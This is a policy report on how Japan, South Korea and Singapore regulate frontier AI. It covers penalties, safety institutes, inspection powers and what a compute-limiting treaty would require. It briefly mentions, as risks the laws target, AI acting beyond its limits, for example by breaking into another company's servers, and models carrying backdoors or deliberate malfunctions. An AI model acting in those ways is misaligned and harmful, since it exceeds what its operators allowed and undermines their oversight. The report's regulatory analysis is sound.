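In its July 2026 AI plan, the government had already promised to keep the law under review. The working group that took up the review has seven members under George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo. They include the head of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

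At the first meeting, on 28 October 2026, members criticised Article 16. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) reports from the minutes that one member thought voluntary information-gathering had worked in some places but not in others, and that binding law might now be necessary for some disclosures. Another pointed out that Article 16 is written for harm that has already happened, so it is doubtful whether officials can demand a report when harm is only likely.

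A third criticism matters most for a treaty. Japan's industry-specific laws mostly govern the use of AI, and members noted that nothing governs the stage at which companies develop and experiment with models. A treaty that limited training compute would apply to that stage.

Cabinet Office officials brought a first draft to the second meeting, on 11 November. They divided AI by capability and risks by type, and proposed binding rules only where highly capable AI posed certain grave risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else. According to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Kyodo news agency report, the government wanted to be able to act against malicious companies that refused to talk to it.

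The group circulated a fuller outline on 18 November, and the government outlined the bill itself on 27 November. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), from the news agency Jiji Press, covers the government's outline, and Tuoi Tre News carries a longer version of the article as *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). Another news agency, Kyodo, also covered the government's outline in a report that IT之家 summarised on 29 November.

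| Element | Draft of 11 November | Outline of 18 November | Outline of 27 November, as reported by Jiji and Kyodo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | Providers of AI above a set capability | Such providers, including foreign ones whose services have a certain level of use in Japan | Providers of high-performance AI with a certain number of users in Japan |
| Safety duty | Measures against specified risks | Measures to protect against AI risks | Measures against cyberattacks, help with biological weapons and AI that exceeds its limits |
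| Reports | Reports to the state | Reports of serious harm, and answers to demands for information | Reports of serious incidents |
| State powers | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations and orders | Recommendations and orders |
| Penalties | For breaking an order | For breaking a reporting duty or an order | For disobeying an order |
| J-AISI | Role under discussion | Larger role, without details | No mention |

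According to Kyodo, the safety duty would require companies to make their AI refuse questions about, for example, attacking computer systems or making biological weapons. They would also have to stop it from acting beyond its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers. People and businesses that only use AI would face no penalty. The 18 November outline also expressed caution about placing the full duties on companies that build someone else's AI into their own products.

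### How the indirect penalties would work

The working group rejected penalties both for developing or using AI and for failing to take a safety measure. It preferred what it called indirect penalties, which apply when a company ignores the government's requests.

If a company's safeguards were too weak to stop its model from giving useful answers to questions about biological weapons, the company would breach its safety duty under the proposal but would not commit a punishable offence. In Kyodo's account, the government would first recommend improvements if it judged the company's measures inadequate. If the company ignored the recommendation, the government could order it to act, and the company would face a penalty only if it still refused. In the group's own explanation of 18 November, penalties could have come one step earlier, for ignoring a recommendation.

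This approach has clear advantages for domestic safety rules, because companies get a chance to correct honest mistakes and officials do not have to define a safe model in criminal law. It suits a treaty less well, because a training run can finish before the government has moved from a recommendation to an order. Officials also need to know whom to write to, and an operator that hides its chips from the authority will never receive a recommendation.

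A treaty law would therefore need to punish failure to declare a data centre even when no authority had asked for the declaration. The 18 November outline comes close, because it lists penalties for breaching a reporting duty as well as for disobeying an order. If the final bill keeps both, a later law could add data centre declarations to the reporting duties and use the same penalties. If the bill keeps only the penalties for disobeying orders, Japan would have to reconsider a choice that the working group made deliberately.

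### Who would inspect, and what a refusal would cost

The evidence for the reported inspections, fines and prison terms is much weaker. They appear in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site. According to Faisal, officials could inspect companies on site if their safeguards seemed inadequate, companies that disobeyed orders could face fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), and individuals could face up to a year in prison. False reports would also bring penalties, and the government could name companies that ignored its recommendations or orders.

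The Jiji and Kyodo reports mention penalties but not on-site inspections, maximum fines or prison terms. The 18 November outline also left the type and size of the penalties open. Inspections would be a normal addition, since Japan's chemical weapons law lets the government demand reports and send officials into certain premises. But the details remain unconfirmed until the government publishes the bill.

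The evidence suggests that a ministry would carry out the inspections. The 18 November outline gives the state the powers to demand information, make recommendations and issue orders, and treats J-AISI separately. Faisal likewise describes "authorities" making the visits while J-AISI assesses the AI's capabilities and whether its safeguards are adequate. Neither source names the ministry or rules out J-AISI staff joining the visits.

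The Cabinet Office is a plausible choice because it runs the review and handles the headquarters' business. But the IPA, whose staff would supply the expertise, answers to other departments. A Cabinet Office minister who wanted IPA staff at an inspection would need either a clause in the bill like the one for NITE or shared control of the IPA.

A fine of 100 million yen would be more than 300 times the maximum fine for refusing a chemical weapons inspector. It would still be small for a frontier developer, at about 0.6 per cent of the cost of a $100 million training run. According to the working group's comparison table, the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide sales or 15 million euros, and American state laws allow up to $1 million. The prison term might worry managers in Tokyo more than the fine, but it would hardly worry an executive who makes the decisions in another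 country.

### What the companies asked for

Six companies gave evidence on 11 November. Three were Japanese (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three represented foreign developers (Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office has not made the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan public. 日本時事新聞 summarises three of the others.

Anthropic Japan told the group that voluntary efforts by developers were insufficient. It supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models, and said that the binding measures should include incident reports and half-yearly risk reports. It also asked for a system in which one evaluation and one report would be valid in several countries. Reports that companies already make under the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme that the G7 countries began in 2023, would count towards the legal duty.

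Google warned against a rigid approach and asked Japan to avoid any duties that apply before a company releases its AI. If the law required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit existing reporting on cyberattacks and to cover only cases such as those that caused serious harm in Japan. It also argued that safety standards should apply to every provider, regardless of its size, its nationality or whether it publishes its models' weights. Anthropic instead wanted the rules to focus on the leading developers.

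SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, asked the government to demand only the information it needed and to limit the burden of handing over trade secrets. It also wanted the rules to work the same way wherever a provider or its servers were located. It argued that otherwise companies that took precautions in Japan would bear costs that foreign competitors avoided.

The outline of 18 November accommodates much of this. It calls for consistency with foreign rules, protection of trade secrets and no duplicate reporting, and it covers foreign providers. A treaty would reopen some of these questions. If it required approval for large training runs, it would have to override Google's objection to duties before release, since those runs take place months before a release.

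Anthropic's half-yearly reports would come closest to a regular declaration, although they would describe risks rather than chips and buildings. Anthropic also asks that an evaluation done in one country count in all others, which would save J-AISI a great deal of work. But if Japan accepted foreign evaluations without repeating any of them, J-AISI would get less practice at finding their errors.

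SB Intuitions' position is politically useful to the government because a domestic developer that would have to obey the law itself has asked for it to cover foreign rivals too. How the law would apply to them in practice is less clear. Working group members asked for effective enforcement abroad, but the reports of the outline mention no duty to appoint a representative in Japan with access to the parent company's records.

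### Staff, money and control

J-AISI had 31 staff in April 2026, including some who also held posts elsewhere, for example at the IPA or the research institute RIKEN. The full-time equivalent must therefore be below 31, but the Cabinet Office gives no number for these shared posts. According to the plan, Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 200 people in September 2025, about 90 of them specialists.

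| Date | Staff | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 31 | Actual number, including shared posts |
| Financial year to March 2027 | 60 | Target |
| Financial year to March 2029 | 100 | Target in the April 2026 roadmap |
| No date | 200 | Aim set by Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi in December 2025 |

The prime minister asked for a staff on the British scale, but the roadmap provides for only half that number by 2029. If an AI treaty were signed in 2027 and took effect two years later, J-AISI would have about 100 people at that point even if recruitment went to plan, and many of them would have other work.

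The Cabinet Office planned to fill part of the gap between 31 and 60 staff with 13 officials on loan from other ministries, but it was still settling the number in April. They were to arrive between April and July 2026 and stay for one to two years. Three would work on administration, five on guidelines for fields such as health care and robotics, and three on security. One would handle cooperation with foreign institutes, and one would survey how people use AI, including improper development and use.

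These officials would bring useful contacts, but an official on a two-year loan could leave after preparing only two annual declarations. National authorities depend on people who remember why a figure looked odd three years ago, so J-AISI would need permanent staff. According to the plan, it has been hiring researchers and AI engineers.

Pay is an obstacle for J-AISI and may affect whether it meets its targets more than the number of approved posts does. In December 2025 a committee of the governing Liberal Democratic Party proposed that J-AISI be allowed to hire experts from Japan and abroad on flexible salaries above civil service rates. The April plan reproduces the proposal, but its own next steps cover funding and ministerial control and leave out pay.

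A supplementary budget gave J-AISI 380 million yen in the 2024 financial year. The 2025 supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen, about 23 times as much, to strengthen the institute. Supplementary budgets are meant for immediate needs and do not guarantee money for later years, so the party committee asked for a stable annual grant from the Cabinet Office and METI.

The same committee wanted the Cabinet Office to share control of J-AISI's work with the existing departments. According to the April plan, this needs study and would require a change in the law. The Cabinet Office planned to finish the study by the end of spring 2026. The amendment to the AI Promotion Act would be an obvious place to make the change, but published accounts of the amendment's outline do not include it.

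### What the staff can do now

In the plan, the Cabinet Office acknowledges that J-AISI lacks the people and equipment to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself. It relies on the work of partner institutes and has recently begun to pay private companies. One national research institute prepared a set of Japanese test data, which J-AISI shared with other countries under its own name. NEC and other contractors built a tool that automatically checks whether an AI system produces harmful content.

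J-AISI also did not check models for deliberate malfunctions or for backdoors, which are hidden ways to change a model's behaviour. The Cabinet Office blames the shortage of staff and money, and concludes that J-AISI has ended up producing only guides for companies. The office made this assessment before most of the new money could have had an effect, and it had some reason to stress the weaknesses because it was arguing for a larger institute. But its examples are specific enough to take seriously.

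The 8.8 billion yen is meant to change this. It will pay for evaluation methods, computing power and a study of how to test frontier models before release. By the 2028 financial year, J-AISI expects to be testing whether models can help people make chemical or biological weapons. The ability to run these tests would help the government judge safety measures under the new bill.

They would help much less with a declaration of computing power, and the plan's roadmap contains no work on counting chips, measuring power use or monitoring data-centre networks. J-AISI could look for those skills at its partner institutes, which include the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology. A treaty would have to make this work a regular duty with dedicated staff, because a partner's research schedule would not let it respond at 48 hours' notice.

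### Independence

The Cabinet Office describes J-AISI as a neutral public third party. Under the April plan, however, J-AISI is also meant to help make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI, a goal that is in some tension with neutrality. Safety work can serve that goal, since customers avoid products they distrust, but a finding that led to the shutdown of a Japanese data centre would work against it.

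The ministries above J-AISI have the same conflict of interest. In a single set of instructions in December 2025, the prime minister told the trade minister to help build up J-AISI and to develop a Japanese general-purpose AI model with willing companies. If that model's developer later filed a doubtful declaration, the minister responsible for the model's success would also oversee the experts checking the figures.

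Shared control would make it harder for one ministry to suppress a finding, because another would know about it. But it would not separate regulation from promotion, since the Cabinet Office also runs the government's effort to increase AI use. Under the rule in the Convention on Nuclear Safety, neither office would be well suited to make the final decision.

J-AISI's director, Akiko Murakami, is also a senior executive and group chief data officer at the insurer Sompo Holdings. Sompo does not develop frontier AI, so her conflict of interest is smaller than an OpenAI or Google employee's would be. It would still be hard to justify in a national authority, whose head would see confidential records from companies that Sompo might insure, buy from or invest in. Appointing a full-time director would be an easy solution.

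J-AISI's access to companies is another weak point. The institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and the April plan includes tests of new models from companies with such agreements. The party committee wanted developers around the world to commission J-AISI to evaluate their models before release. This would build the institute's expertise but also make developers something like its clients. J-AISI would depend less on developers' goodwill if the bill gave the government power to demand information and let the institute use it.

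J-AISI is therefore a better candidate for technical agent than for national authority. A technical agent can have a part-time director and a promotional purpose if another body decides which sites to inspect and what to report. Japan has not yet created such a body for AI.

### What the bill would leave out

The largest gap would be in coverage. The bill concerns companies that offer powerful AI services to people in Japan, whereas a treaty would concern where companies keep chips and train models. Suppose a property company in Hokkaido fills a building with 10,000 AI chips and rents them to a foreign developer, which trains a model there and sells it only abroad. The property company offers no AI service and the developer has no users in Japan, so neither would have to report to the government under the outline, even though the treaty could limit that training run.

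The threshold would differ as well. At the first meeting, officials compared the EU's figure of 10^25 operations with the 10^26 in American state laws. One member expected powerful models to need less computing over time, and wanted to measure their abilities too. The outlines set no number. Ability is a sensible basis for safety duties, but nobody can measure it until a model exists, so an authority that must approve or monitor training in advance would also need a compute threshold.

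Reporting under the bill would also start too late for a treaty that requires a declaration every year, even if nothing has gone wrong. Providers would report serious incidents, and the 18 November outline justifies demands for information on the grounds that officials need to act when serious harm has happened or may happen. Officials could perhaps use a broadly worded power to ask large providers about their computing, but it would not cover landlords or cloud companies.

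If the bill includes on-site inspections, they would be similarly limited. In Faisal's account, they are triggered by doubts about a company's safeguards, so the bill would not provide for routine inspections. None of the accounts of the outline mentions foreign inspectors, but drafters could adapt the clauses on foreign inspectors in Japan's chemical weapons law.

Japan also has work to do on protecting secrets. The 18 November outline calls for care with trade secrets, and the April plan proposes to use Japan's security clearance system at J-AISI. A treaty authority would need firm rules on what its staff may pass to the international inspectorate, because foreign inspectors would take their notes out of the country. These rules would be hardest to apply to staff who split their week between J-AISI and another employer.

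Lastly, the law would have to give the experts a role in using the powers, as the chemical weapons law does for NITE. The larger role for J-AISI in the outline could include such an arrangement, or it could mean only a few more reports.

The government plans to submit the bill to parliament early, which Faisal takes to mean the session that usually opens in mid-January. Drafters still have time to add a power to collect yearly reports on large computing sites, whoever owns them, and a clause that lets a minister delegate inspections to the IPA. Both would be useful without a treaty, since a government that wants to stop dangerous AI has reason to know where the computing power is. If drafters wait until a treaty is signed, Japan will have to amend the same law again, and until then J-AISI will learn to test models but gain no experience checking data centres.

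## South Korea: investigation powers in force but mostly suspended

South Korea already has much of what Japan is still drafting. Since 22 January 2026, its Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) has had powers to demand documents from AI companies, enter their offices and order them to stop breaking the law. But the ministry has promised that, for at least a year, it will use those powers only in exceptional cases. The law that grants these powers also provides for Korea AISI but gives it no powers over companies, so a treaty would have to rely on both the ministry and the institute.

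### A ministry with powers and an institute without them

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024 by merging 19 bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the Korea Legislation Research Institute's English edition (2026), Article 12 is titled "AI Safety Institute" and Article 40 is titled "Fact-finding investigations". The two articles are in different chapters and concern different people.

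Article 12 allows the science minister to operate an institute that analyses AI risks, researches policy and evaluation methods, works with foreign counterparts and supports companies' safety duties. This gives the institute a firmer legal basis than J-AISI, which Japan's AI law does not mention. But the article does not require the minister to operate the institute, so a minister could stop doing so without breaking the law.

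In the ZDNet Korea interview *김명주 AI안전연구소장 "AI 위험은 이제 시작, 쓰지 않은 사람도 피해자 된다"* (2026), Korea AISI's director, Kim Myuhng-joo, said that the institute assesses an AI model's risks and supplies evidence, but neither approves nor halts the model's release. Companies and the government then decide whether to release the model or restrict what it can do.

Of the two, only MSIT could therefore serve as a national authority without South Korea granting new powers to another body. Korea AISI could be its technical agent.

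### How an investigation works

According to the Seoul law firm Shin & Kim, the minister can open an Article 40 investigation after learning of an actual or suspected violation, or after receiving a report or complaint about one. The violation must concern one of three sets of duties: telling people that they are dealing with AI, keeping the most powerful systems safe, or managing "high-impact" AI (AI used in areas such as health care and energy, where mistakes can endanger lives or basic rights).

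The minister can then require the company to hand over relevant material, or can send ministry officials to investigate. Under Article 40, these officials may enter the company's offices and places of business and examine its books, documents and other items. An engineer from Korea AISI works for a research institute rather than the ministry, so could advise the officials but would have no right of entry.

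South Korea's general law on administrative investigations normally requires officials to give written notice seven days before a visit, unless they fear that the company will destroy evidence. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a Schedule 2 plant may get only 48 hours' notice. Korean officials could not easily rely on the exception for a routine inspection, because it is meant for cases where the company is suspected of having something to hide.

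If the investigation finds a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* calls these suspension and corrective orders. A suspension order would be the ministry's most useful power under a treaty, since it could in principle halt an activity rather than only punish it. But the order must be based on a breach of the AI Basic Act, which does not limit how much computing a company may use.

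As enacted, Article 43 allows a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) if a company fails to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, fails to appoint a local representative when required, or disobeys an order. A company that neglects its safety duties can therefore be fined only if it also disobeys an order. Japan's working group proposed the same approach.

The list does not include turning investigators away or withholding documents. The ministry might try to respond to a refusal with an order, but it must first find that the company has broken the Act, and the refusal may prevent it from doing so. For a treaty, this is probably the most serious flaw in Article 40, because the companies with the most to hide would have the most reason to refuse.

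The clause may be rough partly because officials wrote it quickly. According to Asia Economy, a Seoul business newspaper, the ministry added Article 40 at a parliamentary subcommittee meeting on 21 November 2024, and the subcommittee dealt with it the same day.

Companies soon objected that a single complaint could bring officials to their offices. In response, the government planned to soften the clause by listing exceptions in the enforcement decree, the rules that fill in the Act's details. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* criticized the planned exceptions for lacking clear criteria. The scope of the final exceptions remains unconfirmed. For a treaty, the exceptions matter less than what triggers an investigation, because treaty inspections would not start from complaints.

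### Which models and companies the safety duties cover

Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", is the part of the Act closest to what an AI treaty would cover. According to Newsis's *불 붙는 美 'AI 개발 감속론'…韓 'AI기본법' 다시 보니* (2026), a news agency report, the article applies to a system that meets three conditions: it was trained with at least 10^26 operations of compute, it uses the most advanced technology, and it threatens grave harm to basic rights. The developer must then identify, assess and reduce the risks, and maintain a system for monitoring them.

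The compute threshold is 100 times the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training runs, and about 25 times the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

At the rate used earlier for one chip, a data centre with 10,000 chips would need about 230 days to reach 10^26 operations. It would need a little over two days to finish a run that the draft treaty bans, and Article 32 would impose no duty on anyone.

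The other two conditions make the duty harder to enforce. A company could admit to 10^26 operations and still argue that its technology is no longer the most advanced, or that the danger to basic rights is not grave enough. An authority can check the operation count against chips and dates, but it would have to argue the other two conditions with the company's lawyers. A law implementing a treaty would work better if the operation count were the only condition.

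Companies also lack final instructions on how to comply. MSIT published a draft notice in July 2026 on how to meet the safety duty for high-performance AI, but had not issued the final version by 29 October, according to Busan Ilbo's *사내용 AI까지 규제?…한경협, AI기본법 19건 손질 건의* (2026). A companion notice on high-impact AI had been in draft since March. If the ministry ordered a developer to correct its safety measures now, the developer could reasonably ask which standard it had failed to meet.

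Large foreign companies have to appoint a representative in South Korea if they have no address or place of business there. The decree applies this duty to companies that meet any one of three tests:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $7 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least 1 million users a day in South Korea over the last three months of the previous year.

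The representative gives the ministry a point of contact, and accounts of Japan's planned bill do not mention an equivalent. According to Shin & Kim, the representative submits the results of a company's safety measures for large-scale systems, asks the ministry to confirm whether a system counts as high-impact, and supports the safety measures for those that do. These submissions are the closest thing in Korean law to a declaration, but they describe how a company manages risk, not how many chips it has or where it trained the model.

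The duty to appoint a representative also does not cover every foreign developer. A developer with a sales office in Seoul has a place of business there, so it does not need a representative, and the ministry would have to deal with the sales office. A developer that rented Korean chips but sold its model elsewhere might have no Korean users and too little revenue to meet any of the tests for the duty.

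### A pause with no announced end

At a parliamentary audit on 29 October 2025, before the law took effect, Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker from the governing Democratic Party, asked for looser rules on investigations and fines. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that start-ups felt real pressure from the investigations and that the ministry was considering a grace period, Asia Economy reported.

MSIT then announced a grace period of at least one year for both fact-finding investigations and fines. During this period, the ministry investigates only exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths, serious human rights violations or damage on a national scale. It is unconfirmed whether the ministry has opened any such investigation.

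MSIT has set the pause to last until at least late January 2027 but has announced no end date. It could end the pause without going to parliament, since the powers are already law. That makes the pause the easiest Korean obstacle to remove for a treaty.

An extension still seems more likely than full enforcement in January. The ministry can hardly fine companies for not complying with notices it has not issued, and companies are still asking basic questions. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk by September. Of these, 212 concerned transparency, mostly the labelling of AI-generated content, and 117 concerned the definition of high-impact AI.

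The pause will affect MSIT's investigations even after it ends, because the ministry has spent most of the Act's first year answering companies' questions and has gained little practice in demanding records, entering premises or defending an order. Officials who conduct their first AI investigation in 2027 or 2028 will have few precedents to follow. If a treaty took effect soon afterwards, foreign inspectors might join them on their second or third visit.

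### The review of the Act

On 6 November 2026, the National AI Strategy Committee, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, adopted principles for future AI legislation. Under these principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or other existing laws before writing new ones. They should also clarify businesses' existing duties and avoid adding more (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*).

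The committee had practical reasons for wanting some order. Lawmakers introduced 477 bills that mentioned AI in the first 29 months of the current parliament, almost five times as many per month as in the previous parliament, when they introduced 170 in four years.

A law implementing the treaty would fit the first principle but clash with the second. Drafters could amend the AI Basic Act to require declarations and inspections, but these would be new duties on business. The committee allows for quick legislation if AI misuse creates a real danger to life or basic rights that existing law cannot handle. An international commitment is a different justification, and the government would have to decide that it was strong enough.

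The committee also left room for separate laws on defence and national security, which the AI Basic Act excludes, and on fields where industry needs legislation quickly, such as AI data centres. A data-centre law would be the most natural place in the Korean system for a register of large computing sites. However, the committee has competitiveness in mind, and a law written to speed up construction might require little or no information about chips.

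Two other efforts could take up the question. MSIT announced on 30 September that officials and private experts would work together on a national master plan for AI safety, according to 이데일리's *‘국가 AI 안전 마스터플랜’ 속도…민관협의체 10월 본격 가동* (2026). The strategy committee has set up a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to find ten ways to strengthen the government's AI action plan. The task force's published brief does not mention a treaty, though its deadline would suit work on one.

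Between 22 June and 3 August 2026, members of parliament also proposed nine bills to amend the Act, according to 안 (2026), *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*. The most relevant bill, from Kim Sung-won of the opposition People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety.

If the bill passed, officials could in principle designate a dangerous model that used less than 10^26 operations. But they would first have to know the model existed, and the bill alone would not give them information about where the chips are. Another bill, from Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what AI agents may do. Neither bill had become law as of August.

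The amendments that have become law mostly promote AI rather than strengthen its regulation. A package that parliament passed on 30 December 2025 reorganised the strategy committee and supported the training of specialists, as Shin & Kim explain. The rest of the package, which took effect on 21 July 2026, encourages public bodies to buy AI products and helps people who have trouble using AI. None of these changes added to the ministry's power over developers.

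### Objections from companies and from critics

The Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large companies, sent the ministry 19 requests in October 2026. Busan Ilbo describes several that would affect a treaty law, although the federation had domestic rules in mind.

The federation's first request was for lighter treatment of AI that a company uses only for its own work, except high-impact AI. This is sensible for a tool that summarises meetings, but in a law implementing a treaty it could leave a large gap, because a developer can train a very capable model and use it internally for months without selling it. Any exemption for in-house AI would have to exclude models above a compute threshold.

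The federation also wants the law to divide duties between the company that develops an AI model and the company that builds a service with it. American trade groups made the same request while the ministry was drafting the decree. CCIA (2025), which represents computer and communications companies, argued that the term "AI business operator" was too broad and left several kinds of company unsure of their duties. BSA (2025), a software industry group, told the ministry in December that concerns it had raised in October were still unresolved.

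They have a point, and a treaty would make it more pressing. If a data centre's owner, the cloud company and the developer all have the same reporting duty, each can assume that another has fulfilled it. Dividing the duty clearly would help the authority as much as the companies.

Other objections concern the regulator's reach. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, criticises broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" that could misdirect oversight. Start-ups worried more about the disruption of an investigation than about the fine. In 2025, a group of 65 Korean specialists in AI law began work on possible amendments, including changes to investigations and penalties, according to Asia Economy's *Criticism of the "De Facto Regulation Law"*.

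Other critics think the Act does too little. At an event in Seoul on 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won said it was unclear who had to manage which AI, and that the Act had no adequate procedure for assigning blame or compensating victims when an AI agent caused an accident (ZDNet Korea, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, 2026). 양 (2025), in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, places the Act between Europe's emphasis on rights and America's emphasis on industry, and finds that it leans towards industry.

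Despite their differing complaints, both camps want clearer duties. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told 조 that the definition of high-impact AI should be in binding law rather than a ministry notice. A treaty's thresholds should be in binding law too. A ministry can revise a notice quickly as chips improve, but a company facing a serious penalty will challenge a rule that parliament never approved.

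The critics have the stronger case on the size of the penalty. A fine of 30 million won is about a thirtieth of the maximum reported for Japan's planned bill, and even that maximum is small for a frontier developer. Fear of an investigation may deter a small Korean company, but a large foreign one has lawyers to handle an investigation.

### Korea AISI's staff, money and access

Korea AISI's host body, the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), develops its own AI technology. The government planned a staff of about 30 for the institute when it opened. The institute's current staff size and budget are unconfirmed.

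The science ministry's spending gives an upper limit. *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차* (박, 2026) reports figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained for the draft 2027 budget.

| Part of MSIT's draft 2027 budget | Amount | Share of the total | Change from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models, computing and data | 6.149 trillion won | 65.2% | +116% |
| AI safety and trust | 27.4 billion won | 0.3% | +36% |
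| Whole ministry | 9.431 trillion won | 100% | Not reported |

The 27.4 billion won has to cover testing, work against deepfakes, and ethics and impact assessments, so Korea AISI can receive only part of it. At recent exchange rates, the whole sum is about a third of the 8.8 billion yen that Japan gave J-AISI in one supplementary budget. But the Korean money comes from a regular annual budget, which makes it easier to hire permanent staff.

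According to ZDNet Korea, the institute evaluated the safety of models in the government's programme to develop Korean foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other companies can build on. It also took part in assessments for the technology company Kakao and the National Assembly before they put AI systems into use, and it has worked with a Singaporean institute to test AI agents.

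Kim expects such tests to become more expensive. To find out whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack, for example, evaluators have to let it search for a weakness, break in and reach a goal, and repeat the exercise many times. Kim said the institute could not do every evaluation itself and wanted specialist companies to take over particular fields.

That is a reasonable plan for domestic testing. A national authority would have to be more careful about outsourcing, because a contractor that checked one developer's records might work for a competitor the next year. The authority would need its own staff for at least the most sensitive records. None of the work Kim described involved counting chips, measuring a data centre's power use or reconstructing a training run from logs.

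The institute has asked the government for a shielded test facility, cut off from outside networks, where Korean companies could test their AI using the facility's own computers and evaluation tools. If the government paid for it, the staff would learn to run a secure computing site, a skill closer to what a technical agent needs than writing test questions.

Access to models is the weakest part of Korea AISI's position. Kim said the main unsolved problem was securing the right to examine models before their release, and that companies do not give the institute access just because it wants to evaluate something. Kim hoped to gain access through diplomacy and rule changes. MSIT's powers under Article 40 help little, because the ministry cannot use them on the basis of a general wish to test a model.

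Kim's comments on accidents are closer to the work a treaty would require. Kim wants companies to log the instructions an AI system received and the actions it took, and wants a procedure for obtaining information about accidents abroad that harm Korean users. A treaty authority would use similar logs to reconstruct what a data centre's chips had been doing. If parliament required logs for accident investigations, it could later extend the requirement to AI training.

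Independence is a problem for both bodies. As national authority, MSIT would check declarations about chips that it had paid for itself. Its draft budget includes 3.85 trillion won for servers with AI chips, about 140 times the amount for safety and trust. That would buy roughly 85,000 chips at the price Scher and colleagues used for Nvidia's H100, although newer models cost more.

The ministry also sponsors the Korean foundation models that Korea AISI evaluates, so it would face the same conflict as Japan's trade minister if one of their developers filed a doubtful declaration. The institute is housed in ETRI, which gives its staff some distance from the minister, but ETRI also has AI projects to protect.

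### The amendments a treaty would need

Even with the pause lifted, MSIT could not make the routine inquiries a treaty would require. Suppose a Korean property company rents 10,000 chips to a foreign developer, and the electricity bills suggest much heavier use than the developer has described. A treaty authority would ask for an explanation, but MSIT could not do so under Article 40, because no one had a duty to report the use and a puzzling electricity bill is not a violation. The property company may not even fall under the Act, since Shin & Kim describe it as a law for AI developers and companies that deploy AI.

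| Treaty task | Korean law in December 2026 | Amendment needed |
|---|---|---|
| Collect yearly declarations | Safety results for certain models above 10^26 operations | A duty on owners and users of large computing sites to report chips and training runs |
| Make routine inspections | Entry after a suspected violation, report or complaint | Entry to check a declaration, without suspicion |
| Act within 48 hours | Normally seven days' written notice | An exemption from the notice rule for treaty inspections |
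| Admit foreign inspectors | Entry for ministry officials | Rights and duties for international inspectors and their Korean escorts |
| Punish refusals and false figures | Fines of up to 30 million won, mainly for disobeying orders | Separate offences, with fines linked to a company's revenue |
| Cover military sites, if the treaty does | Defence and security outside the AI Basic Act | Matching rules in the planned security law |

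The first change matters most because several of the others depend on it. Once companies have a duty to declare, a missing or false declaration is itself a violation, which officials can investigate under their existing powers. The authority could then investigate serious doubts under Article 40 and make routine visits under a new clause.

The law would have to keep the two clauses separate. If inspectors could enter a data centre only after an accusation, every routine inspection would look like one. Companies would contest visits they might otherwise accept, and their share prices could fall when the inspections became public.

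Korea AISI's role would require fewer changes to the law. Article 39 already covers the "Delegation of authority and entrustment of tasks", and Parliament could use it to let the minister send the institute's engineers on inspections, as Japan's minister sends NITE's. Article 41 treats some non-officials as officials when penalties apply. Parliament could use it to make the engineers liable like civil servants if they leaked a developer's secrets or took a bribe.

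The law would also need rules on what those engineers may pass to the international inspectorate. The Federation of Korean Industries already objects to publishing details of safety measures, saying that many of them reveal core technology. It would rather have developers give the information directly to the companies that use their models. A confidential declaration to an authority would meet much of that objection, provided companies trusted the authority to keep it secret.

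Lastly, parliament would have to decide whether MSIT should have final authority. It could let MSIT collect declarations but give another body the power to order inspections and sign the national return. The trade and industry ministry has relevant experience from administering the chemical weapons law, but it also promotes industry. An office under the prime minister would be less involved in the chip budget, but it would depend on MSIT and Korea AISI for nearly all its expertise.

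## Singapore: a regulator, a foundation and a university institute

Singapore has no AI law and no designated AI regulator, according to *AI Watch*, the law firm White & Case's guide to AI rules around the world. But on 7 October 2026 its parliament passed a bill that will let the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) license large data centres, collect reports from them and fine them. These powers could be easier to use under a treaty on computing power than the investigation powers in South Korea's AI law, because they apply to the buildings that house the chips.

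A foreign official might mistake any of three bodies for Singapore's AI safety authority: IMDA, its non-profit subsidiary the AI Verify Foundation, and Singapore AISI, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University (NTU). All three work on AI testing, sometimes on the same projects, but only IMDA has compulsory powers.

| | IMDA | AI Verify Foundation | Singapore AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Statutory board | Non-profit company owned by IMDA | The Digital Trust Centre, hosted by NTU |
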